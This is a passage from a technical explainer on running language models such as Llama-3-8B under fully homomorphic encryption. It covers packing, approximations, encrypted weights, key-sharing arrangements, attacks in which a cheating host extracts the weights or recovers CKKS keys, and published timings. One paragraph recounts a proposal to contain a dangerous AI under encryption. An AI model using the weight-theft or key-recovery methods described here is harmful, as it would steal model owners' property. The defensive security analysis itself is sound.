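A refinement called baby-step giant-step saves another rotation. The host rotates the encrypted vector only once, by one place, and multiplies the original and rotated versions by the first two diagonals as before. It then multiplies the same two versions by the last two diagonals, which it has shifted by two places in advance. These last two products add up to (29, 73, 25, 37), and rotating that sum by two places gives (25, 37, 29, 73). Adding the first two products, which sum to (5, 33, 81, 77), gives the correct answer after two rotations in total.

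With this refinement, the number of rotations grows with the square root of the matrix's width. For a feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B, Garimella and colleagues count 272 rotations, compared with 24,579 for a row method that packs several rows together where they fit. This reduction depends on the host shifting the diagonals without rotating ciphertexts, which it can do because it can read the weights.

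In practice, vectors rarely fill a ciphertext. A token's 4,096 numbers take up only an eighth of 32,768 slots, and filling the rest with zeros wastes most of each operation. Cachemir instead interleaves eight copies of the vector, each offset to line up with a different diagonal of the matrix, so one multiplication handles eight diagonals. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, Yu and colleagues report 512 multiplications and 52 rotations, compared with 4,096 and 375 with zero padding.

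Readable weights need preparation too, because the host has to encode them as polynomials before multiplying. When Fan and colleagues adapted a packing method designed for BERT, a much smaller model, one layer of Llama-3-8B required 425,984 encoded polynomials. Preparing them took 28 of the 44 seconds spent on the layer's matrix products. Themis arranges the data so that each encoded diagonal serves many tokens, which cut the preparation to about one second. Encoding everything in advance would avoid the delay but use far more memory. In Cachemir, the encoded weights of Llama-3-8B occupy hundreds of gigabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the original weights at two bytes each.

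### Replacing softmax, SiLU and normalisation

SiLU multiplies a number *x* by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. GELU, which GPT-2 and BERT use, has a similar shape. The host replaces each function with a polynomial that approximates it over a chosen interval. A polynomial of degree 15 takes four levels, and one of degree 127, which Garimella and colleagues use for GELU, takes seven.

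The interval matters as much as the accuracy. Fan and colleagues give a bound under which the required degree grows in proportion to the interval's width. Outside the interval, the polynomial soon diverges from the function and can produce enormous values. Designers therefore first run sample texts through the unencrypted model and record how large the numbers get at each step.

Division and square roots often use iterative methods. To find 1/*a*, Newton's method starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with *x*(2 − *ax*). If *a* is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next guesses are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.2499994. Each round takes two successive multiplications, so three rounds use six levels. The method fails if the first guess is too far off. If *a* is 20 and the first guess is again 0.2, the next guesses are −0.4, −4 and −328, while the correct answer is 0.05. Llama models use a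 normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides each number by the root mean square of its list and so needs an inverse square root. Cachemir computes the inverse square root iteratively, while Themis and the Llama-2-7B system use polynomials.

Softmax is harder because it compares exponentials. If one score is 30 lower than another, its exponential is about ten trillion times smaller and disappears in the noise. Both Llama systems use a method that avoids such extremes:

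1. The host subtracts a constant from every score so that all of them are zero or less. This leaves softmax unchanged. Finding the true maximum would require comparisons, so the constant comes from measurements on sample texts.
2. It divides the scores by a power of two, such as four, and approximates their exponentials over the resulting narrow range.
3. It squares every result and divides by the sum of the squares, which has the same effect as doubling the original scores. Two rounds undo a division by four.

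For example, suppose softmax gives 0.6 and 0.4 for two scores. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31, which are the softmax values for scores twice as large.

The division in step 3 needs only one sum for each row of scores. The Llama-2-7B system puts these sums in a separate ciphertext and does all of softmax's bootstrapping there, so it never bootstraps the many ciphertexts that hold the scores. Most slots in the separate ciphertext would otherwise be empty, so the system fills them by splitting one long polynomial into shorter ones and evaluating those in parallel. The main computation takes eight levels, down from 13 in the original version of the method.

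### Outliers

A few numbers inside a language model are far larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the largest input to RMSNorm in the tests for *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* was 2,244. One such number widens the interval that the polynomial has to cover, so the host has to use a higher-degree polynomial for every slot. Outliers also interfere with bootstrapping, which is designed for values between −1 and 1. The host can divide by a known bound beforehand and multiply by it afterwards, but dividing by 1,024 loses ten bits of precision.

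Some of these outliers appear when the model processes certain special tokens for the first time. The Llama-2-7B system puts those tokens in front of every prompt and computes their keys and values in advance, without encryption, since the tokens reveal nothing about the user. The extreme values then occur before the encrypted computation starts. This method reduced the largest RMSNorm input to 7.65 and the largest SiLU input from 23 to 10.8, but the largest softmax input fell only from 39 to 33.

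Other outliers recur at the same positions in the list for many different tokens. The system spreads them out by multiplying the list by a rotation matrix, which changes the individual numbers but not the list's length as a vector. For example, a suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). This geometric rotation is unrelated to rotating slots. The designers build the rotation and its inverse into the neighbouring weight matrices beforehand, so the model's output stays the same and the host has no extra work. The largest output of the down matrix was 311 originally, 12 with the added tokens, 15 with rotation, and 1.9 with both.

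These measures still depend on sample texts being representative. Fan and colleagues compared two collections of general English text and found similar ranges overall, though some positions differed. They widened each interval by 20% but don't guarantee that every prompt will stay within the intervals. If a prompt didn't, the host couldn't tell that the answer was wrong, because it would see only ciphertexts.

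### The encrypted cache

To generate a new token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Ordinary systems store them in a key-value cache so each step processes only the newest token. FHE systems before Cachemir mostly focused on processing a whole prompt at once, and their packing methods assumed a fixed number of tokens. Cachemir's packing lets the cache grow while it stays encrypted.

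In a toy version, a ciphertext has eight slots and each token's key has four numbers, so the keys for two tokens, A and B, fit in one ciphertext. The host stores the keys alternately, as a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on, and arranges the new token's query as q₁, q₁, q₂, q₂ and so on. It can then compute both scores with one multiplication and two rotations. It multiplies the two ciphertexts, adds a copy of the product rotated by four slots, and then adds a copy of that sum rotated by two, which leaves the scores for A and B in alternating slots.

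Adding a token to the cache also takes little computation. If the last ciphertext holds only one key, every second slot is empty. The host puts the new key in those slots of another ciphertext, with zeros elsewhere, and adds the two ciphertexts. Cachemir stores the values differently, spreading each token's numbers across several ciphertexts so that the averaged result is in the interleaved order the output matrix needs. With Llama-3-8B, each ciphertext of keys holds eight tokens, and a cache for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 gigabytes.

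Once the matrix products involve only one token, the approximated functions take most of the time. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that these functions take more than 70% of the time per token in Cachemir. Some of them act on very few numbers. For example, softmax may need only one division, but CKKS would use a ciphertext with 32,768 slots for it. ROSETTA converts that number to TFHE, looks up the answer in a table, and converts the answer back to CKKS. For a softmax over 1,024 scores, this took 22 seconds, compared with 44 seconds when everything stayed in CKKS.

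A single TFHE table has about 2,048 entries, which is too coarse for numbers that vary widely. An earlier system that used such tables for all these functions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 116% on average. ROSETTA divides the range into segments, gives each its own table, and puts more entries where the function changes fastest. This raised perplexity by only 1.4%.

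### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the host multiplies the result by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It can send the encrypted scores to the user, who decrypts them, chooses a token and sends back its encrypted embedding. This is simple, but the user has to stay online and exchange messages for every token of the answer.

If the host chooses the next token itself, it must do so without seeing the scores. Picking the highest score requires many comparisons, and so do the usual methods of choosing at random among the leading candidates. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that suits CKKS better. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the host draws a random number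 between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.6, which lies between the first two totals, it chooses the second token. The host can compare the random number with all the totals in parallel.

The result is an encrypted vector that should be (0, 1, 0). The host multiplies it by the embedding table to get the chosen token's list of numbers, which becomes the next input. But a polynomial can't reproduce the sudden jump from 0 to 1, so the vector might come out as (0.02, 0.95, 0.03), which makes the next input a blend of three tokens. Neighbouring entries in a vocabulary usually have unrelated meanings, and the errors build up as the text grows. In one test, a reply that began in English soon turned into the letters "MS" repeated.

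Rho and colleagues reorder the vocabulary so that similar tokens sit next to each other. Accidental blends of neighbouring tokens still occur, but they stay closer to the intended meaning. In Llama-2-7B, the neighbours of "connection" were originally the German word "zurück" and "Active", and became "Connection" and "connect". Lim and colleagues still consider fully private text generation an open problem, because no system yet combines an encrypted cache, encrypted token choice and an encrypted embedding lookup.

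### Unmodified and altered models

Researchers can also change the model to suit the encryption. Garimella and colleagues removed GELU from a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch, which let them merge two matrices into one. The feed-forward block ran about 11 times faster, but perplexity rose from 2.69 to 3.34. *PowerSoftmax* replaces softmax with a variant that is easier to approximate and trains the model with it. *HEAT* (Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues, 2026) takes a milder approach, fine-tuning an existing model so that its weights adapt to rougher approximations. On GPT-2, this reduced iterations by a factor of 3.1 and bootstraps by a factor of 1.6.

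Al Badawi and colleagues classify only 20% of the implementations in their survey as model-preserving, which requires an unmodified model and a fully encrypted prompt. The prompt requirement excludes systems such as the Llama-2-7B one, which needs no retraining and accepts 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128. That is enough to protect a confidential question about a public document, but it would not protect a confidential document.

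The survey found that accuracy stays high up to Llama-3-8B. However, POLARIS, the survey team's open-source framework, so far runs encrypted inference only on the much smaller BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini. The figures for larger models come from individual papers that measured perplexity on different texts, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Source | Model | Test | Original | With approximations or simulated errors |
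|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | 5.49 | 5.49 |
| *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| Yu and colleagues (Cachemir) | Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| Yu and colleagues (Cachemir) | Llama-3-8B | Recognising paraphrases | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 12.67 | 12.79 |

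The first two rows simulate an error of 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, at each step. With an error eight times larger, perplexity rose to 5.51 for Llama-2-7B and 6.33 for Llama-3-8B. Fan and colleagues found that some functions tolerate much larger errors. When they allowed SiLU an error about 80 times larger than 2⁻¹², the combined degree of its polynomials across all layers fell from 2,048 to 736, and perplexity stayed at 12.79.

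These results are good evidence that the approximations themselves do little harm. There is less evidence about complete encrypted runs, which add noise from CKKS and bootstrapping. Fan and colleagues measured errors of about 0.0001 from a single bootstrapping step, well below the error their approximations allow. They caution that this doesn't show how errors accumulate over a whole model, and they report no perplexity for encrypted execution. Their only encrypted test of the output used one 128-token prompt, and all three runs predicted the expected next token.

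## What changes when the weights themselves are encrypted

The encrypted language models described so far all leave the weights readable on the host. Encrypting the weights too hides them from the host, but the host then has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts and store a much larger model. Someone also has to decrypt the answers without revealing the weights.

### What the published systems protect

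FHE papers usually include a threat model, which defines the attacker and what the system hides from them. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs Llama-3-8B on several GPUs. In its threat model, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and only the user's query and the values computed from it are secret. *Themis* (Fan and colleagues) goes further by listing the weights as public information and explicitly leaving them unprotected. Leaving weights unprotected is reasonable for Llama-3-8B, which anyone can download, but not for a secret model.

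Other papers aim to protect the server's proprietary model, but only from the user. Yu and colleagues intend Cachemir to keep the weights confidential from the client, while the server holds them in plaintext. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) has the same goal, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) lists several other systems that share it. A reader could easily mistake this for a defence against theft of the weights from the host.

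*FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025) comes closer to encrypting the weights. It runs convolutional networks, which mostly classify images. A diagram in the paper shows a user sending encrypted data to an encrypted model, but in the threat model the server holds the weights in plaintext. The researchers write that they could extend FHEON to encrypted weights but did not pursue this because they were focusing on user privacy and on practical speed and memory use.

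The timings from these systems, such as Cerium's 43 seconds to process a prompt with Llama-3-8B, therefore do not measure FHE with encrypted weights. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers rarely encrypt the weights. Most assume that the model is public or that its owner is also the host. In both cases the host can use unencrypted weights and avoid the slower multiplications.

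### Early proposals for encrypted AI

The idea of encrypting a whole AI system is older than any of these papers. In December 2010, the year after Gentry's breakthrough, Paul Christiano proposed on the forum LessWrong running a potentially dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, to contain the AI rather than protect it from theft. The computer running it would handle only ciphertexts, so the AI could not influence anyone until a key holder decrypted its output.

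In 2017, Andrew Trask published a tutorial on training a neural network with encrypted weights. His reasons for encrypting them were that thieves could not use a stolen copy and that the network's predictions would be meaningless to anyone without the key. Christiano's post described no implementation, and Trask's network was tiny, so neither shows how much extra computation encryption would require for a large model.

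### What one multiplication costs

When the weights are encrypted, the host has to multiply two ciphertexts for every weight matrix. Existing systems already do this when they multiply queries by keys, but each layer of Llama-3-8B has seven weight matrices, which account for most of the layer's arithmetic unless the text is very long.

Rizomiliotis and colleagues measured how long the basic CKKS operations take. In the table, one unit is the time it takes to multiply a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers at the smallest setting.

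| Operation | *N* = 4,096 | *N* = 8,192 | *N* = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext × readable numbers | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Ciphertext × ciphertext | 2.7 | 12.3 | 60 |
| Relinearisation | 16.1 | 80 | 477 |
| Rescaling | 7.6 | 38.5 | 175.7 |

Multiplying two ciphertexts is only about three or four times slower than multiplying one ciphertext by unencrypted numbers. Most of the extra time goes to relinearisation, which turns the three polynomials of the product back into two. With an *N* of 16,384, multiplication and relinearisation together take 537 units, compared with 16 for multiplying by unencrypted numbers, or 34 times as long. The ratio was similar for a convolution filter, a small grid of weights that a network slides across an image. Encrypting the filter made its multiplications 36 times slower.

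That figure leaves out rescaling, because the researchers assumed that another protocol would refresh the ciphertexts between layers. A system that relies on FHE alone has to rescale whether or not the weights are encrypted. Including rescaling in both cases reduces the ratio from 34 to 3.7. The same happened in two fully connected layers, which resemble a language model's matrices more closely than a filter does. Encrypting the weights slowed multiplication in these layers by factors of 20 and 36 without rescaling, but only 3.1 and 4.1 with it.

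The host can also relinearise less often. A matrix product adds up many products, and the host can add their three-polynomial forms first and relinearise only the sum. It can postpone rescaling in the same way. With hundreds of products in each sum, the multiplications account for most of the computation and the ratio is again close to four, which is a better estimate than 36 for a language model's weight matrices.

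Encrypting the weights doesn't use up more levels either. In Cachemir, a multiplication takes one level whether or not the other factor is encrypted, so the host should not need to bootstrap more often. In the ROSETTA measurements mentioned earlier, the approximated functions took more than 70% of Cachemir's time per token. If everything else became four times slower, each token would take about 1.9 times as long, and if it became 36 times slower, about 11.5 times as long. Both estimates assume the host can read the encrypted weights from memory fast enough.

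Some shortcuts stop working, however. *ENSI* (2025) uses a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so the host can subtract, skip or add each input instead of multiplying it by a weight. To do this, the host has to see each weight's value, which encryption hides.

Rizomiliotis and colleagues suggest encrypting only part of the model. They tested this on a network that sorted small images into ten classes with about 80% accuracy. When they revealed 80% of its weights, attackers who filled in the rest with simple guesses averaged at most 28% accuracy, compared with 10% for picking classes at random. The matrix multiplications ran about four times faster than with full encryption. But the researchers assumed that the attacker had too little data to train the model further. Someone who stole most of a language model's weights could fill the gaps and continue training on public text, so this result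 is weak evidence of how well partial encryption would protect such a model.

### Turning encrypted products into ordinary ones

Newer methods avoid many of the slow CKKS operations by treating a ciphertext as a list of ordinary numbers. If the host has one ciphertext for each column of an encrypted matrix, it can put the random polynomials into a matrix A and the masked values into a matrix B. The key holder decrypts by computing S·A + B, where S is the secret key written as a matrix.

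To multiply the encrypted matrix by an unencrypted matrix U, the host computes A·U and B·U, two ordinary matrix multiplications that don't require the key. The results form a valid ciphertext of the product, because S·(A·U) + B·U equals (S·A + B)·U.

If the second matrix is also encrypted, as A′ and B′, the host must compute four products: A·A′, A·B′, B·A′ and B·B′. They correspond to the four terms from multiplying two single ciphertexts. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, so the key ends up on the wrong side in some of the terms. The host corrects this by transposing encrypted matrices (swapping their rows and columns) and then relinearises.

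Ordinary matrix multiplication is fast because programmers have been tuning the standard BLAS routines for it since 1979. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) uses these routines for encrypted matrices. The numbers in a ciphertext are too long for a single BLAS multiplication, so the host splits them into shorter pieces. This takes about four BLAS multiplications if only one matrix is encrypted and 12 if both are. The researchers therefore put the slowdown for large square matrices at a factor of 4 to 12.

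The table shows how long one processor thread takes to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication* (Park, 2025) also estimates the time for a 2018 method that uses slots and rotations.

| Source | Neither encrypted | One encrypted | Both encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method, estimated by Park | – | – | More than 19 hours |
| Park | 1.47 s | 17.1 s | 85.2 s |
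| Bae and colleagues | – | 6.8 s | 41.2 s |

Encrypting the second matrix makes the calculation five or six times slower, close to the estimate from the individual operations. Park's method is about 800 times faster than the 2018 method, so older claims that encrypted weights are too slow to be practical may be out of date.

The factor of 12 is still optimistic, because it counts only BLAS multiplications. Transposing took 16.8 of the 41.2 seconds, and the whole calculation took about 23 times as long as a single BLAS multiplication in the same experiments. For matrices four times as wide, the factor was between 12 and 17, depending on the method. These comparisons also use 64-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor. AI chips normally run language models with 16-bit or shorter numbers, which is much faster, so the gap between encrypted and ordinary inference is far larger than these factors.

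The 41.2-second calculation was accurate to about 9 bits relative to the largest entry, while the Llama systems are designed to be accurate to about 12 bits. A second method from Bae and colleagues took 42.6 seconds and reached 17 bits.

### One token at a time

A model multiplies each weight matrix by a matrix with one column per token when it processes a long prompt, and by a single column when it generates text. Bae and colleagues timed both cases for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, using their more accurate method for encrypted weights.

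| Tokens processed together | Readable weights | Encrypted weights | Encrypted weights, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 s | 0.88 s | 0.88 s |
| 64 | 0.52 s | 1.44 s | 0.02 s |
| 4,096 | 6.8 s | 42.6 s | 0.01 s |

A token processed alone takes about 85 times as long as one in a batch of 4,096. In a large batch, the processor reads each encrypted weight from memory and uses it thousands of times. With a single token, it uses each weight only once, so it spends much of its time moving numbers and converting them into the format that BLAS needs. The researchers regard their code as a prototype and expect that better programming could reduce this overhead.

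Encrypting the weights only doubles the time for a single token, because the version with readable weights has much of the same overhead. The layers of Llama-3-8B contain about 7 billion weights, or roughly 416 matrices of this size. At these speeds, one processor thread would need about six minutes per token for the matrix products, compared with three minutes for readable weights. GPUs would be much faster, but the host would also have to bootstrap and convert between ciphertext formats.

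Batching makes better use of the hardware. In *Fast Batch Matrix Multiplication in Ciphertexts*, Cheon, Kang and Lee (2025) multiplied an encrypted 64 by 2,048 matrix by an encrypted 2,048 by 2,048 matrix in 7.5 seconds, 29 times faster than Park's method, which works best when the matrices are about as wide as *N*. A host generating text could form such a batch from 64 conversations, but this kind of packing would require all 64 users to encrypt their prompts with the same key.

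### How large the encrypted weights become

A CKKS ciphertext contains two polynomials. If each has *N* = 65,536 coefficients, the security limit allows about 1,760 bits per coefficient. The ciphertext is then about 29 megabytes and holds 32,768 weights, or 880 bytes per weight instead of the usual two. Llama-3-8B would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes.

This is an upper bound because the limit also applies to the evaluation keys, which have a larger modulus. With the 1,400-bit ciphertext modulus in the TurboFHE benchmark, each weight takes up 700 bytes.

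The owner can also encrypt each matrix with fewer levels, since it needs only as many as the prompt's ciphertext has left when the host uses that matrix. In Cachemir, the query, key and value matrices start with about five levels. At 40 bits per level, plus about 50 bits for the final result, the modulus would have 250 bits and each weight would take 125 bytes.

Bae and colleagues recommend multiplying the matrices at an even lower modulus, a very low one, just before bootstrapping raises it again. Their ciphertexts use 54 bits and store one weight in every coefficient, which fits twice as many weights as slots would. The more accurate method, which they used for single tokens, stores four 94-bit numbers for each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

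| Format | Bytes per weight | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit numbers | 2 | 16 GB | 2 TB |
| CKKS at the security limit | 880 | 7 TB | 880 TB |
| CKKS with a 1,400-bit modulus | 700 | 5.6 TB | 700 TB |
| CKKS with five levels | 125 | 1 TB | 125 TB |
| Method for single tokens, 94 bits | 47 | 376 GB | 47 TB |
| Coefficient packing, 54 bits | 13.5 | 108 GB | 13.5 TB |

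Compression can roughly halve the size of the encrypted weights. One polynomial in each new ciphertext is random, so the owner can send a short seed instead and the host can regenerate the polynomial from it. This saves storage and network traffic, but the host still needs the full polynomial during the calculation.

FHE causes part of this growth even when the weights are readable. Readable weights need one polynomial where encrypted weights need two, so at five levels Llama-3-8B with readable weights would still take up about 500 gigabytes, consistent with the hundreds of gigabytes that Cachemir reports. Encrypting the weights doubles this figure and also rules out two ways of saving memory.

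One way to reduce the memory needed for unencrypted weights is to encode them only when needed. Themis does this and runs Llama-3-8B on a single GPU with peak memory use of 58.9 gibibytes. Another way is to compress the encoded weights. Cerium's layout repeats the weights many times to save rotations, which would expand Llama-3-8B to 112 terabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues found that this repetition produces long runs of equal numbers in the encoded polynomials. Storing each run only once reduces the memory more than 100-fold, to about one terabyte. Ciphertexts look random and contain no such runs, so an owner who encrypts the weights would need a layout that stores each weight only once.

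The owner would also have to encrypt the embedding table instead of giving it to users, and the host would have to look up encrypted tokens in it.

Encryption does not hide the model's architecture, because the host has to know which operations to perform. Rizomiliotis and colleagues write that hiding the architecture is possible in theory but would take too much computation to be practical.

Nobody appears to have published a complete run of a language model with encrypted weights. Researchers have demonstrated the parts separately, including multiplying encrypted matrices 16,384 numbers wide and multiplying ciphertexts by ciphertexts in the attention blocks of Llama models. The estimates above combine results from different machines and settings, so a real system could be considerably slower or faster.

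### Who decrypts the answer

Zama, a company that develops FHE software, advises against encrypting the weights. One reason, according to its *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, is that multiplying two encrypted numbers is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. The CKKS measurements above don't support so large a gap, but Zama's software uses TFHE, which works differently. A harder objection to answer, which Zama raises first, is that it is unclear who can decrypt the result if the owner encrypts the weights with one key and the user encrypts the prompt with another.

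The simplest solution is to use only the owner's key. The owner publishes a public key, which lets anyone encrypt data but not decrypt it. Users encrypt their prompts with this key, and the host sends the encrypted answer to the owner, who decrypts it and forwards it to the user over an ordinary secure connection. The host can then batch prompts from different users. But the owner has to be available to decrypt every answer, and can read it. The owner could also read any prompt the host passed on. A bank that runs the model on its own premises to keep its prompts private would lose much of the benefit.

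The owner might instead give the host a conversion key that turns ciphertexts under the owner's key into ciphertexts under the user's key. The user could then decrypt the answer without the owner's help. But the conversion key also works on the encrypted weights, so a host and a user who cooperated could convert the whole model and decrypt it, and on a customer's own premises the host and the user are the same organisation.

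Multi-key FHE lets the host combine ciphertexts under different keys. If the owner's key is *s* and the user's is *t*, the product of an encrypted weight and an encrypted input is:

(c₀ + c₁·s)(d₀ + d₁·t) = c₀d₀ + c₁d₀·s + c₀d₁·t + c₁d₁·s·t

Decrypting the answer requires both the owner's key, *s*, and the user's key. The owner computes the part that depends on *s*, adds noise to protect the key, and sends the result to the user, who completes the decryption. Neither has to reveal a key to the other. But the ciphertexts are larger, relinearisation must handle more combinations of keys, and the owner still has to help decrypt every answer.

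Threshold FHE uses one public key but divides the secret key among several parties. In the toy scheme from earlier, the secret key was the pair 3 and 8. One party could hold 700 and 450, and the other 303 and 558. The shares add up to 3 and 8 modulo 1,000, but neither share alone reveals anything about the key. To decrypt the ciphertext (47, 405, 90), the first party computes 47 × 700 + 405 × 450, which is 150 modulo 1,000. The second party gets 231 the same way. These add up to the mask, 381, and subtracting it from 90 gives 709 modulo 1,000, which rounds to the correct answer of 7. In a real scheme, each party also adds noise to its contribution.

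Rizomiliotis and colleagues propose an arrangement of this kind, in which the model's owner and the user generate the keys together. Its security depends on the parties not pooling their key shares, because together they can decrypt the weights as well as the answers.

| Arrangement | Who has to help decrypt an answer | Who could decrypt the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's key | Owner | Owner |
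| Conversion key | User | Owner, or host and user together |
| Multi-key FHE | Owner and user | Owner |
| Threshold FHE | Enough of the key holders | Enough of the key holders together |

### A host that cheats

The table, like most of the systems above, assumes an honest-but-curious host, which may study everything it receives but performs the agreed calculation. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that FHE does not guarantee that the host performs the calculation correctly, and they leave hosts that return incorrect results outside their threat model.

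A cheating host can give the user a wrong answer in plaintext-weight FHE, but in encrypted-weight FHE it can try to steal the model. The host could replace the encrypted answer with some of the encrypted weights and submit those for decryption. The key holder cannot tell the difference by looking at the ciphertext. If the host also controls an ordinary user account, it receives the decrypted weights as a reply. This attack works whether one owner decrypts alone or several parties decrypt jointly, unless they can check what they are decrypting.

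How much the host can steal this way depends on what the key holder releases. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If the key holder returns a two-byte score for each, every reply token can carry 256 kilobytes, and the host could extract all 16 gigabytes of weights in about 62,500 tokens, the length of a short book. If the key holder returns only the chosen token, each reply token carries about 17 bits, and extracting the weights takes roughly 7.5 billion tokens. In that case, limiting each account's use would protect the weights.

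A stronger defence is to require a cryptographic proof that the host performed the agreed calculation. Such proofs exist in principle, but producing one for an entire encrypted language model would add a great deal of work to an already very slow calculation. Zama also warns that a model's correct answers can help an attacker imitate it, which encryption does not prevent.

### How decrypted answers can reveal the key

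CKKS has another weakness when the key holder shares decrypted results, because the noise that CKKS leaves in them can reveal the secret key. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described this weakness in a 2021 paper.

In the toy scheme, the encryption of 2 consisted of the random numbers 417 and 256 and the masked value 503. The key holder removes the mask and gets 204, which normally rounds to 2. If the key holder publishes 204 without rounding it, an attacker who has the ciphertext can subtract it from 503 to get the exact mask, 299. The attacker then knows that 417 times the first part of the key plus 256 times the second part equals 299 modulo 1,000. If the key holder also publishes 505, the unrounded decryption of the ciphertext for 5, the attacker gets a second exact equation and can solve the two for the key, 3 and 8.

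In CKKS, an attacker who sees a single ciphertext and its decrypted result can recover the secret key *s* without tampering with anything. The decrypted result equals c₀ + c₁·s exactly, noise included, so the attacker can subtract c₀ and usually divide by c₁ to find *s*. Li and Micciancio recovered keys this way from several widely used software libraries.

This matters less in plaintext-weight FHE, because users decrypt their own answers and normally have no reason to send the raw numbers back to the host. In encrypted-weight FHE, the owner might routinely decrypt answers for strangers. A host with a user account would have both the ciphertexts and the decrypted results, and the key it recovered would decrypt the entire model.

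The remedy is to add enough fresh random noise to each result before sharing it to hide the existing noise. In 2022, Li, Micciancio, Mark Schultz and Jessica Sorrell calculated how much is necessary. Adding more noise makes the answer less accurate, so designers may need a larger scale factor and therefore a larger modulus. The amount of added noise also has to allow for the worst case. In 2024, Qian Guo and colleagues recovered keys from systems that had based it on typical calculations.

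Releasing only the chosen tokens also helps, because it withholds the low digits that the attack needs. It does not fully replace the added noise, because a cheating host could design calculations in which the choice of token depends on those digits.

### When the developer is its own host

A developer that runs its models in its own data centre can avoid some of these problems. It doesn't need to hide users' prompts from itself, so it can encrypt everything with a single key. The many machines that run the model would hold only ciphertexts, and a small, separate system would decrypt the answers.

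The developer would still have to protect the secret key, because anyone who obtains it and a copy of the encrypted weights can decrypt the weights. But the key is much smaller than the weights. With an *N* of 65,536 and coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, it fits in about 16 kilobytes, and software can also generate it from a random seed of 32 bytes.

This improves on ordinary encrypted storage, where the inference machines must receive the key or the decrypted weights. With FHE, those machines never need the key. The developer could keep it in a few specially built machines that very few employees can access and that release only chosen tokens. An administrator who took over an inference server would find no readable weights there.

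But a decryption key is easier to carry away than terabytes of weights, since an employee could write its 32-byte seed on a slip of paper. The thief would still have to copy the encrypted weights, which are larger than the originals, but the developer may guard them less carefully because they are encrypted. The system that decrypts the answers also has to stay online with the key in memory, so the developer must protect that memory from its own administrators.

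Encrypted inference also does not protect the weights before deployment. Training normally produces unencrypted weights, which the developer must then encrypt. An intruder who gains access to the training machines or an unencrypted backup can steal the model without breaking any encryption.

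## How fast encrypted inference is, and what faster hardware could add

All the timings below are for encrypted inference in which the host can read the weights, so inference that hides the weights from the host would take at least as long.

In late 2026, the fastest systems take 20 to 25 seconds to process a 128-token prompt (roughly 100 words) with Llama-3-8B on eight GPUs. Writing the answer then takes at least half a minute per token.

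### Published timings

Inference has two stages, and their timings differ. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, and decoding produces the output tokens one at a time. BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million weights used mostly to classify text, needs only a single pass similar to prefill.

THOR, the earliest system in the table, ran BERT-Base on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip from 2020. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs fewer rotations. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which handles longer texts. The times that You and colleagues quote are for Sylph, a later version of the Llama-2-7B system.

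| System | Published | Model | Encrypted tokens | Hardware | Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | 2025 | BERT-Base | 128 | 1 A100 | Single pass | 602 s | Sources disagree |
| MOAI | 2026 | BERT-Base | 128 | 1 H200 | Single pass | 141 s | Average over 256 texts |
| MOAI | 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 8 | 1 GPU | Prefill and first token | 225 s | Sum of parts, averaged over a batch |
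| Llama-2-7B system | January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 128 of 4,096 | 8 RTX 4090s | Prefill | 85 s | One layer × 32 |
| Llama-2-7B system | January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 128 of 4,096 | 8 RTX 4090s | Decoding | 33 s per token | One layer × 32 |
| Cachemir | February 2026 | Llama-3-8B | Up to 512 | 1 A100 | Decoding | 97 s per token | Sum of parts |
| AEGIS | April 2026 | BERT-Base | 128 | 4 A100s | Single pass | 193 s | Whole run |
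| AEGIS | April 2026 | BERT-Base | 2,048 | 4 A100s | Single pass | 5,036 s | Whole run |
| Sylph | 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | Prefill | 116 s | Quoted |
| Sylph | 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | Prefill | 20 s | Quoted |
| Themis | September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | Prefill | 366 s | Whole run |
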